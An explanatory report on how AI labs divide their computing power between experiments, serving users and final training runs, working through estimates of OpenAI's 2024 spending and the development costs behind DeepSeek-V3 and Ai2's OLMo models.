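# How AI labs divide their compute between experiments, serving users and final training runs

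## What a lab's chips are used for, and why the largest run need not grow with the total

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have the most computing power. They use specialised chips, mainly Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, housed by the hundred thousand in data centres. The work those chips do is called compute. It can be measured in operations, chip-hours or money, and these measures often give conflicting results. Operations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a large model in 2026 takes on the order of 10^26 FLOP.

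AI labs spend far more on compute than on their other running costs. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and $1.7 billion on staff, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The share of such spending that goes to training the models the public ends up using can be small. Labs' total compute has grown several-fold a year, but the largest training runs known to outsiders have not grown as fast since about 2025. At least part of the reason is that other jobs compete for the same chips.

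### The competing uses

Pretraining is the first stage of making a model. Thousands of chips work on a single job for weeks or months while the model learns to predict a large body of text, code and other data. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts it based on its scores. A model might write fifty versions of a short program and learn from the few that pass a set of tests. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), lists science problems, coding and honest, harmless conduct among the things RL post-training teaches. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, explains that post-training also includes techniques such as supervised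 fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers.

A final training run is the whole sequence of pretraining and post-training that directly produces a released model. Labs also pretrain and post-train models that they never release. A lab could therefore use most of its compute for pretraining but little of it for final training runs.

Before a lab commits months of chip time to one model, it tests the recipe on a smaller scale. It may run an ablation, which means training the same small model twice, for example with and without a new way of filtering the data, and comparing the results. It may also do a derisking run, which means training a half-size version of the planned model to find faults and predict results. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tried to measure this work from outside. It catalogued 36 pretraining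 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, so experiments are growing along with other uses of compute. The catalogue covers only ideas that made it into the two finished models, so it leaves out the chip time spent on ideas that failed.

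Labs also use chips for a less visible job, generating synthetic data. For example, a strong model generates a million worked solutions to mathematics problems, a checking program removes the wrong ones, and the lab trains its next model on the rest. Although the chips are running a model rather than training one, the purpose is development.

Labs also use compute on whole models that they keep internal. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that charts Anthropic published in December 2026 show three such models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest that Anthropic had released. An internal model may be a failed attempt, a teacher that produces data for smaller models, or a product that is not ready, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. Tallies of released models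 exclude its compute until the lab releases it.

Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and serving is doing this for outside users, such as a person asking ChatGPT to plan a week of meals or an insurer whose software sends a thousand claims to be summarised. One request takes very little compute, but OpenAI has around a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to R&D, which here means all development work, from experiments to final training runs. Anthropic, by contrast, estimated in its stock-market filing that less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

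The lab's own staff also use its models. An engineer might ask a model to find a bug, or leave an AI agent (a model that takes many steps on its own) to launch experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. This use is growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors, and proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute.

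Finally, some chips sit idle. When one part fails, thousands of chips wait while the job restarts from its last saved copy. Capacity that a lab holds for the afternoon peak in requests may go unused at four in the morning. New chips also sit idle until they are installed. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months from delivery, a lag that had shrunk to weeks by the end of that year.

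Sources sometimes divide these uses differently. Serving, RL post-training, synthetic data generation and internal agents all involve running a model, so a figure for "inference" can be much larger than a figure for serving users. Separating serving from R&D compute, which includes final training runs, is more useful for studying flagship runs (a lab's largest final training runs to date). Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

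### The total and the largest run

In November 2026, Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a yearly rate of close to $40 billion.

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time in physical terms. Its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into computing speed by estimating which Nvidia chips OpenAI was renting. It counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same speed on paper. By its estimate, the fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to 1.74 million, a seventeenfold rise in two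 years. Computing speed grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

For some years, the largest training runs kept up with growth of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a range of 4x to 6x. According to a note in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth roughly mirrors the trend in training runs, but data on closed models is thin after early 2025.

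The limited evidence from the later period suggests that the largest runs have fallen behind the earlier trend. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which took about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. If the fivefold trend had continued from there, the record in December 2026 would be near 5 x 10^27 FLOP, but no disclosed run comes close. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, as 机器之心 reports. There are only guesses for the larger Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, assumes about 3 x 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.

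The largest known run may not be the largest, because most labs do not publish the size of their runs and an unreleased model could already have broken the record. Nesov expects Anthropic's next big pretraining run to take around 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP, which would still fall short of the old trend. Filings and power disclosures show the growth in total compute, while the evidence that growth in flagship runs has slowed is one estimate for Grok 4, a statement from Anthropic about most of its models, and the absence of any known larger run.

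### How a share turns into a run

The size of a training run is the product of five quantities:

*operations in a run = chips in the fleet × peak speed × share given to the run × utilisation × duration*

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if nothing slowed it down. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a workload achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is separate from idle time, when a chip has no job to run. A chip at 30% utilisation is running its job the whole time, but at 30% of its peak speed.

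Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 30% of them, or 30,000, for its flagship run. Later it has a million chips of the same type and uses 10%, or 100,000, for the run. If utilisation and duration have not changed, the run is 3.3 times as large, while the fleet has grown tenfold. The lab was not short of chips; it used the other 900,000 for other work. Similarly, if a fleet quadruples each year while the flagship run doubles, the run's share halves every year, and a share of 30% falls below 4% in three years.

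OpenAI's fleet shows how small a share can be enough. At the end of 2025 it came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the figure on which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the unit, and about half that, 990 trillion, in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds. At 30% utilisation the whole fleet would do

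*1.7 million × 9.9 x 10^14 × 0.30 × 7.8 million ≈ 4 x 10^27 FLOP.*

A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 2.5% of that, or about 43,000 chips for three months. Grok 4, at 5 x 10^26, would have needed about 13%. These shares apply only while the run lasts. Over a full year, if the fleet stayed the same size, the 10^26 run would use about 0.6% of OpenAI's chip-hours.

The uncertainties in these numbers are too small to raise the share from 2.5% to 30%. Epoch AI's range for the fleet is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, which puts the share for a 10^26 run between 3.5% and 2%. Numerical precision matters more. A lab that trains in 8-bit gets twice as many operations from an H100 as it would in 16-bit at the same utilisation, so a FLOP count that doesn't state the precision is ambiguous by a factor of two. The gap can be wider on newer chips, and Nesov gives a ratio of 4.4 to one for Nvidia's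 Rubin generation. Utilisation is the least certain of the five terms because labs seldom publish it. For example, Anthropic's disclosure did not fit the earlier estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for its models, and Nesov moved to about 0.4.

On the old trend, a flagship run would have required 5 x 10^27 FLOP, more than OpenAI's entire fleet of late 2025 could do in 90 days. But Epoch AI expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to grow their computing power about fourfold in 2026. With a fleet four times as large, OpenAI could physically do such a run by the end of 2026, but it would have to take roughly a third of its chips away from customers, experiments and everything else for three months.

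Epoch AI calculates from 38 models that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because chips and methods keep improving, and past some length a lab does better to start later with the improved ones. Epoch AI thinks this source of growth could end after 2027, and labs would then have to use more chips per run to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

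New chips and data centres also arrive in large batches. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for the largest single site doubles every seven months, and Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. A run that starts just before a big site opens will look small compared with the lab's total compute half a year later, so the way a lab divides its compute is only one of several possible explanations for the gap.

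A lab with a bigger site does not have to do a bigger training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat the run behind GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, more than 20 times in a month. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. A lab can use that capacity for one very large run or for many experiments.

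### From operations to dollars

Labs report money and analysts estimate FLOP, so nearly every figure for the division of compute involves a conversion:

*cost of a run = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The bracket gives the number of operations one chip actually performs in an hour. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s takes about 94 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024, and at that price the run costs about $180 million. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, roughly ninety times as much. Doubling the utilisation halves the cost, and any uncertainty about the use of 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic makes the cost proportionally uncertain.

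Epoch AI also estimates the size of a company's fleet from its cloud spending and the price of compute. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A year's total reflects the average fleet of that year, which for a company growing this fast is much smaller than the fleet in December. Epoch AI therefore fits a growth curve to the two totals to estimate the spending rate at the end of 2024, which comes to about $3.6 billion a year. Dividing that by an hourly price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 209,000 H100-equivalents. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the same method gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million estimated from the power disclosure. That agreement is the best reason to trust the figure, although the two methods differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

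Even with perfect accounts, a run's share of the money would differ from its share of the chip-hours or the operations. A lab might, for example, put half its chip-hours into a training run on Nvidia's GB200 chips, each worth 2.53 H100-equivalents, at $4 per chip-hour, and the other half into serving on H100s at $2. Utilisation might be 40% in training but only 10% in serving, because a chip generating an answer piece by piece spends most of its time fetching the model from memory. The prices and utilisation rates are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

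| Measure | Training run | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 50% | 50% |
| Money | 67% | 33% |
| Operations at peak speed | 72% | 28% |
| Operations performed | 91% | 9% |

All four rows describe the same lab in the same month. Measures of real fleets disagree in similar ways. In 2025 Anthropic's reported cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, while an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper Amazon and Google chips may explain some of the difference, as may growth late in the year, or the memo may be wrong about a competitor. Contract terms also affect the bill. Dina reports that about half of Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026, $5.0 billion, went on short-term compute that costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. H100-equivalents are an incomplete measure too. Epoch AI finds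 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x.

### Bills, investments and contracts

Of the very large numbers reported in the press, only rental bills can serve as the total when calculating shares of compute. A rental bill pays for chip-hours in a particular period, so it makes sense to ask what share went to a particular run. Capital spending buys chips and buildings that will be used for years. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, some of it on leases and power contracts for capacity that does not exist yet. Adding rental bills to capital spending counts the same hardware twice, because a TPU that Google buys and Anthropic rents appears in both Google's investment and Anthropic's bill.

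Contracted capacity is even further from present use. Anthropic's filing lists more than $895 billion of expected future spending, about half of it due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). By September 2026 the company had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts, about ten times what it was thought to be running at the end of 2025. Anthropic may never use all of it, and either side can end the SpaceX contract at 90 days' notice, according to 龙玥 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Any training run would look negligible next to these totals, whatever share of the working chips it used.

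Labs' rental bills also cover different things. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and Anthropic pays for that compute and books the revenue. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, it paid for the compute itself and OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue. This kind of serving therefore appears in Anthropic's compute bill but not in OpenAI's for that period, and Epoch AI thinks the difference may shift its estimates by 10% to 25%.

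Estimates must also account for timing, because a lab pays for a model's training months before releasing it. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI compares each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

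## OpenAI in 2024: about a tenth of R&D compute went to released models

Epoch AI got its figure of a tenth for OpenAI by dividing the cost of the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models by what OpenAI spent in 2024 on compute for developing models. Journalists at The Information and the New York Times learned the spending figure from documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, but Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final training runs from outside the company. OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover practically all the compute it used.

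### The R&D bill

The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years", meaning that each year's accounts show only part of the cost. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted the $1 billion as $2 billion of actual spending. It combined research and training because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes the two. Its estimate for R&D was therefore $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the $6.8 billion total.

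The two-year schedule is a guess, and it is not entirely clear what the research item means, according to a note in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Even if two years is right, $2 billion may be too high, because the 2024 accounts would normally also include half of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2023. If OpenAI spent $500 million in 2023, it spent $1.5 billion in 2024, and its R&D bill that year was $4.5 billion.

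### The cost of the released models

GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, accounts for most of the smaller sum. Epoch AI had better evidence about the run's chips and dates than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, with a 10% chance that the true value is below each range and a 10% chance that it is above. Epoch AI based the chip count on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another analyst's estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

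For ranges like these, the geometric midpoint (the square root of the two ends multiplied together) is a better central value than the average, because the uncertainty is about ratios. The three midpoints give

*63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.*

If the errors in the three ranges are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million. Epoch AI's later figures fall within that span. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining, and says in a note that the run probably cost slightly less than Grok 4's, which it puts at around $500 million.

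For the other models, Epoch AI started with training compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. GPT-4o was the general model behind ChatGPT from May 2024, GPT-4o mini was a smaller and cheaper version, and Sora Turbo was a video generator. The o-series are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI presumed they were built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so it counted only the extra training. The costs below assume 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and the same $2.12 per chip-hour.

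| Released models | Epoch AI's range | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days | $390 million |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5 x 10^25 FLOP | $44 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $6 million |
| Sora Turbo | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $20 million |
| o-series | 1% to 30% of its base models' compute | $3 million |
| Others, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute | $4 million |

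The total is about $470 million. Epoch AI's own total is slightly higher, at about $480 million, as expected when adding ranges with long upper tails. Dividing that $480 million by $5 billion gives a final-run share of 9.6%.

The list covers models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, a period one quarter later than the spending. Epoch AI calls this lag a rough heuristic, and the result depends heavily on it. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 but released it in 2025. Counting only releases from calendar 2024 would exclude GPT-4.5 and leave about $90 million, or less than 2% of R&D compute spending. For GPT-4o the lag may be too short, since OpenAI could have paid for part of its training in 2023.

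A training run that takes a small share of a year's spending can still use a large share of the chips while it lasts. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 386,000 at the end, it had around 210,000 in mid-July. A cluster of 63,000 would have been 30% of that, or between 19% and 48% using Epoch AI's range for the cluster's size. So OpenAI probably used between a fifth and a half of its computing power on one model for about four months. The same cluster would have been less than 4% of the December 2025 fleet.

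### How far the tenth can move

| Change to the estimate | Final-run share of R&D spending |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.6% |
| Research compute amortised over one year | 12% |
| Over three years | 8% |
| Over four years | 7% |
| GPT-4.5's run cost $200 million | 6% |
| GPT-4.5's run cost $750 million | 17% |
| A second run of $500 million counts as final | 20% |
| Final runs cost $3.60 per chip-hour | 16% |
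| Every range for the models at its lower end | 3% |
| Every range for the models at its upper end | 37% |

The cost of GPT-4.5 affects the result more than the amortisation schedule does, although the schedule looks like the weakest part of the calculation. Even if Epoch AI were wrong about all the models in the same direction, final runs would still come to well under half of R&D spending.

OpenAI may well have made the second run in the table. The Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported that OpenAI had made multiple training runs for its GPT-5 project, code-named Orion, at about half a billion dollars each. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at that model. Only the run that produced GPT-4.5 counts as a final training run, and an abandoned predecessor belongs with the rest of R&D. Counting both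 would put the share of R&D compute spent on flagship-sized runs, successful or not, at about a fifth.

A large model that OpenAI trained in 2024 and never released would not change the share, because the $5 billion already includes its cost. The share would rise only if OpenAI had sold the model to customers without announcing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, leave out such models and doubt that they matter much. They think OpenAI probably either released its largest models or built the private ones by adding a little training to released models.

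The price of $3.60 per chip-hour comes from dividing OpenAI's $6.8 billion cloud bill by the chip-hours implied by its disclosed power. If the fleet grew steadily, it averaged about 214,000 H100-equivalents over 2024, or 1.9 billion chip-hours. The $3.60 is well above the $2.12 assumed for GPT-4.5. Storage and networking may explain some of the gap, as may older chips that cost more for the speed they deliver. But if OpenAI also paid the average price for its final runs, Epoch AI's estimate of their cost is 40% too low.

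These figures are all shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. If final runs achieved twice the utilisation of OpenAI's other R&D work, their 9.6% of the spending would have bought about 17% of the operations.

### The quality of the documents

OpenAI gave the documents to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. Even if that quarter made up a third of the year's R&D spending and the projection was off by 25%, the share spent on final training runs would change by less than one percentage point. Epoch AI also checked the totals against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. OpenAI was making large losses, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave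 a margin of about 50%, which is plausible.

A bigger concern is that OpenAI sent these projections to possible investors while raising money, and they included a measure of profit that left out training costs, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*. This gave OpenAI an incentive to book ambiguous costs as training instead of inference. Whether it did so is unknown. If it did, the true R&D bill was less than $5 billion and the final-run share was more than a tenth.

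The inference figure presumably leaves out Microsoft's serving of OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI estimates used at most about a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's whole fleet. Including it would not change final runs' share of R&D, but would lower their share of all spending on OpenAI's models from about 7% to between 5% and 6%.

### What the other $4.5 billion paid for

The remainder of the R&D spending was calculated by subtraction, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen an itemized list of it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) presents the finding under the heading "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", but Epoch AI's more careful descriptions also mention synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The remainder also includes the derisking runs for GPT-4.5, any failed attempt at Orion, and the cost of any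 chips that OpenAI rented for research and left idle.

The non-final share also includes work on models released after March 2025. For example, OpenAI released the full version of o3 that April, but Epoch AI's list includes only the December preview. Any 2024 spending on the full version or later models therefore counts as non-final, even if it went into a final training run. This is a large omission for a fast-growing lab, because much of its spending at any moment is on unreleased models.

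OpenAI's own categories suggest that "experiments" is too narrow a label for the R&D compute that did not go to released models. The reports list $3 billion for compute "to train models" and a smaller amount for research compute. If those labels mean what they seem to mean, OpenAI spent some $2.5 billion on training that did not directly produce a released model. Some of it must have been small trial runs, which are clearly experiments, but a full-sized run with disappointing results is a different thing. Experiments took more than half of OpenAI's total compute spending only if everything else in the remainder cost less than $1.1 billion. Two abandoned runs at the cost Seetharaman gives would account for nearly all of that.

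The estimate supports only a narrower claim than the one in the heading, namely that most of OpenAI's R&D money in 2024 went to something other than the final training runs of models it released by March 2025. Denain and Wu later found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

### Later figures for 2024 and 2025

Two later sets of figures can be used to check the 2024 split, but they give conflicting results. According to the technology site The Decoder, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* reported from leaked documents that OpenAI paid $3.77 billion for inference on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 figure is twice that in the investor documents. If OpenAI's total compute spending was still $6.8 billion, only $3 billion remains for R&D, and the final-run share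 rises to 16%. The share would be 26% with the total of $5.6 billion that AI News' *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025) cites from earlier reports. But the same article quotes a source who said that OpenAI paid for most of its training with Microsoft credits, which a total based on cash would leave out.

OpenAI's audited accounts fit the investor documents better. Zitron published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. In 2024 OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D, including staff, and $2.65 billion on cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products. If R&D compute cost $5 billion, that left $2.8 billion for salaries, employee shares and all other R&D expenses. If OpenAI booked all its R&D compute as R&D, that compute cost at most $7.81 billion, and final training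 runs made up at least about 6% of it, unless the released models cost less than Epoch AI estimates.

The accounts for 2025 help to explain the leaked inference figures. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft that year were $17.2 billion, including $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. Everything outside R&D totaled $6.6 billion for the full year, less than the $8.67 billion of Azure inference that the leaked documents show for nine months. Unless the two sets of documents use different prices, OpenAI booked at least $2 billion of inference as R&D. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning could account for that. The leaked figure for 2024 probably includes such work too. If so, it overlaps with the $5 billion and is weaker evidence against that number than it first appears.

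The sources all put R&D and inference at a similar size in 2025, but they differ on which was larger. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates inference at about $8.8 billion, based on revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33% after inference costs. It also estimates that 40% to 50% of the inference served non-paying users. The two totals fit Epoch AI's roughly even split for that year. R&D made up 62% of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which suggests that it was larger than inference, and Zitron believes that this 62% most likely paid for training. But OpenAI also rented from other clouds and may have divided its compute there differently.

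| Year | R&D | Inference or cost of revenue | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, investor documents | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | Compute, with two-year amortisation |
| 2024, audited | $7.8 billion | $2.7 billion | All costs, including staff |
| 2025, projection and estimate | $9 billion | $8.8 billion | Compute |
| 2025, audited | $19.2 billion | $7.5 billion | All costs, including staff |
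| 2025, expenses to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | Services from Microsoft only |

Cost of revenue is an unreliable proxy for spending on inference. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counted the compute for free users as marketing in the first half of 2025, which would explain why its reported marketing spending was so much higher than the year before.

None of the figures for 2025 separates final training runs from other R&D. The share spent on final runs probably fell that year, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute nearly doubled while GPT-5, its flagship model released in August, likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI would have had to spend heavily on other released models to keep the share at a tenth.

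### The $50 billion for 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, up from about $30 million in 2017. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), he gave a single sum for developing and serving models. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation in which OpenAI planned to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of around $600 billion for compute alone, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition. Neither of these longer-term figures separates R&D from inference.

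If OpenAI divided its $50 billion as it seems to have divided earlier budgets, with half for R&D and a tenth of that half for final runs, it would spend $2.5 billion on the final runs of released models. At the 2024 price of $2.12 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, that would buy about 1.3 x 10^27 FLOP across all of them. Continuing the old trend of fivefold growth a year would require about four times as much for the flagship alone. Cheaper chip-hours would narrow the gap, but OpenAI's spending has grown only about threefold a year, so a constant share of it could keep up with fivefold growth only if the cost per operation fell by 40% every year.

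## DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo: what is spent before the final run

Two smaller developers have published more than OpenAI about the work before a final training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, gave an exact price for DeepSeek-V3's final training run and listed what it excluded. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, counted the chip-hours it used for development work on its OLMo models.

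### How a lab develops a training recipe

A training recipe consists of the model's architecture, the mixture of data, and settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters (its internal numbers). Labs can't calculate the best choices in advance, so they test different options on models small enough to train many times.

Many of these trials are ablations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one for multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict more than the next token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained a small model on 1.33 trillion tokens with and without the technique, then repeated the comparison with a much larger model and 540 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek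 trained another four models to test a new way of balancing the load between the experts.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens. By that formula, each small ablation took about 0.6% of the final run's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and each large one about 2%. Training all eight models took about 11% as much compute as the final run and tested only two of the choices DeepSeek had to make.

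Choosing the data mixture can take many more runs, because there are many ways to combine web pages, code, textbooks and other sources. *LinMix* (2026) trained 1,024 models of 100 million parameters each to find good mixtures for larger models. Each small model took 1.7 chip-hours, compared with 1,700 for a target model with 4 billion parameters. All 1,024 together took about 1,800 chip-hours, slightly more than the target run.

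Labs also need to know whether a small-scale result will hold for a large model. For this they build a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained with the same recipe. They measure each model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts text, and fit a curve such as

*loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)*

The floor is the loss that would remain no matter how long the lab trained, and A and α are numbers fitted to the results. The lab then uses the curve to predict the large model's loss. In the invented example below, the floor is 1.70 for both recipes. With each tenfold increase in compute, the loss above the floor shrinks by 30% for recipe A and by 35% for recipe B.

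| Training compute | Loss with recipe A | Loss with recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.40 | 2.42 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 10^25 FLOP (predicted) | 1.87 | 1.83 |

A lab that stopped testing at 10^21 FLOP would choose recipe A, which is the wrong one for a large model. The four runs on each ladder together use about 1.1% of the planned run's compute, nearly all of it in the largest. The ladder is also useful during the large run, which probably has a fault if its loss rises above the prediction.

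Hyperparameter sweeps, which repeat the same training with different settings, are especially common in post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its latest model series, explains that the theory of RL is less developed, so the team ran each post-training stage several times to find the best settings for a given model.

Before training at full size, a lab may do a derisking run on a smaller model. DeepSeek tried its reinforcement learning method on a model with 30 billion parameters before using it on one with 660 billion, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Even then, the large run can go wrong. If the loss suddenly jumps and doesn't recover, engineers go back to an earlier saved copy and lose the work done since. DeepSeek never had to do this while training V3. Ai2 lost at least one day of a five-day reinforcement learning run to instability while training Olmo 3's largest reasoning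 model.

### How small runs add up

The total compute used by these trials is easy to underestimate because each one is small. The following example uses invented numbers for the runs a lab might make before training its flagship model.

| Work | Runs | Size of each, relative to the final run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-mixture trials | 200 | 0.1% | 20% |
| Small ablations | 100 | 0.3% | 30% |
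| Hyperparameter sweeps | 40 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Upper rungs of scaling ladders | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Large ablations | 10 | 2% | 20% |
| Derisking runs | 4 | 5% | 20% |
| All | 364 | | 120% |

No run before the final one uses more than a twentieth of the final run's compute, but together these earlier runs use 1.2 times as much. The final run accounts for 45% of the total, before counting any failed full-size attempts, synthetic data generation or idle chips.

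Ai2 made 375 development runs with 7-billion-parameter models for an earlier OLMo series. On average, each run used 0.3% of the energy of the final run for OLMo 2 7B. Its 156 runs with 13-billion-parameter models also averaged about 0.3% of the energy of the corresponding final run.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

DeepSeek published its technical report in December 2024. It gave the cost of training V3 on H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market:

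| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total isn't what DeepSeek paid. According to the report, the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

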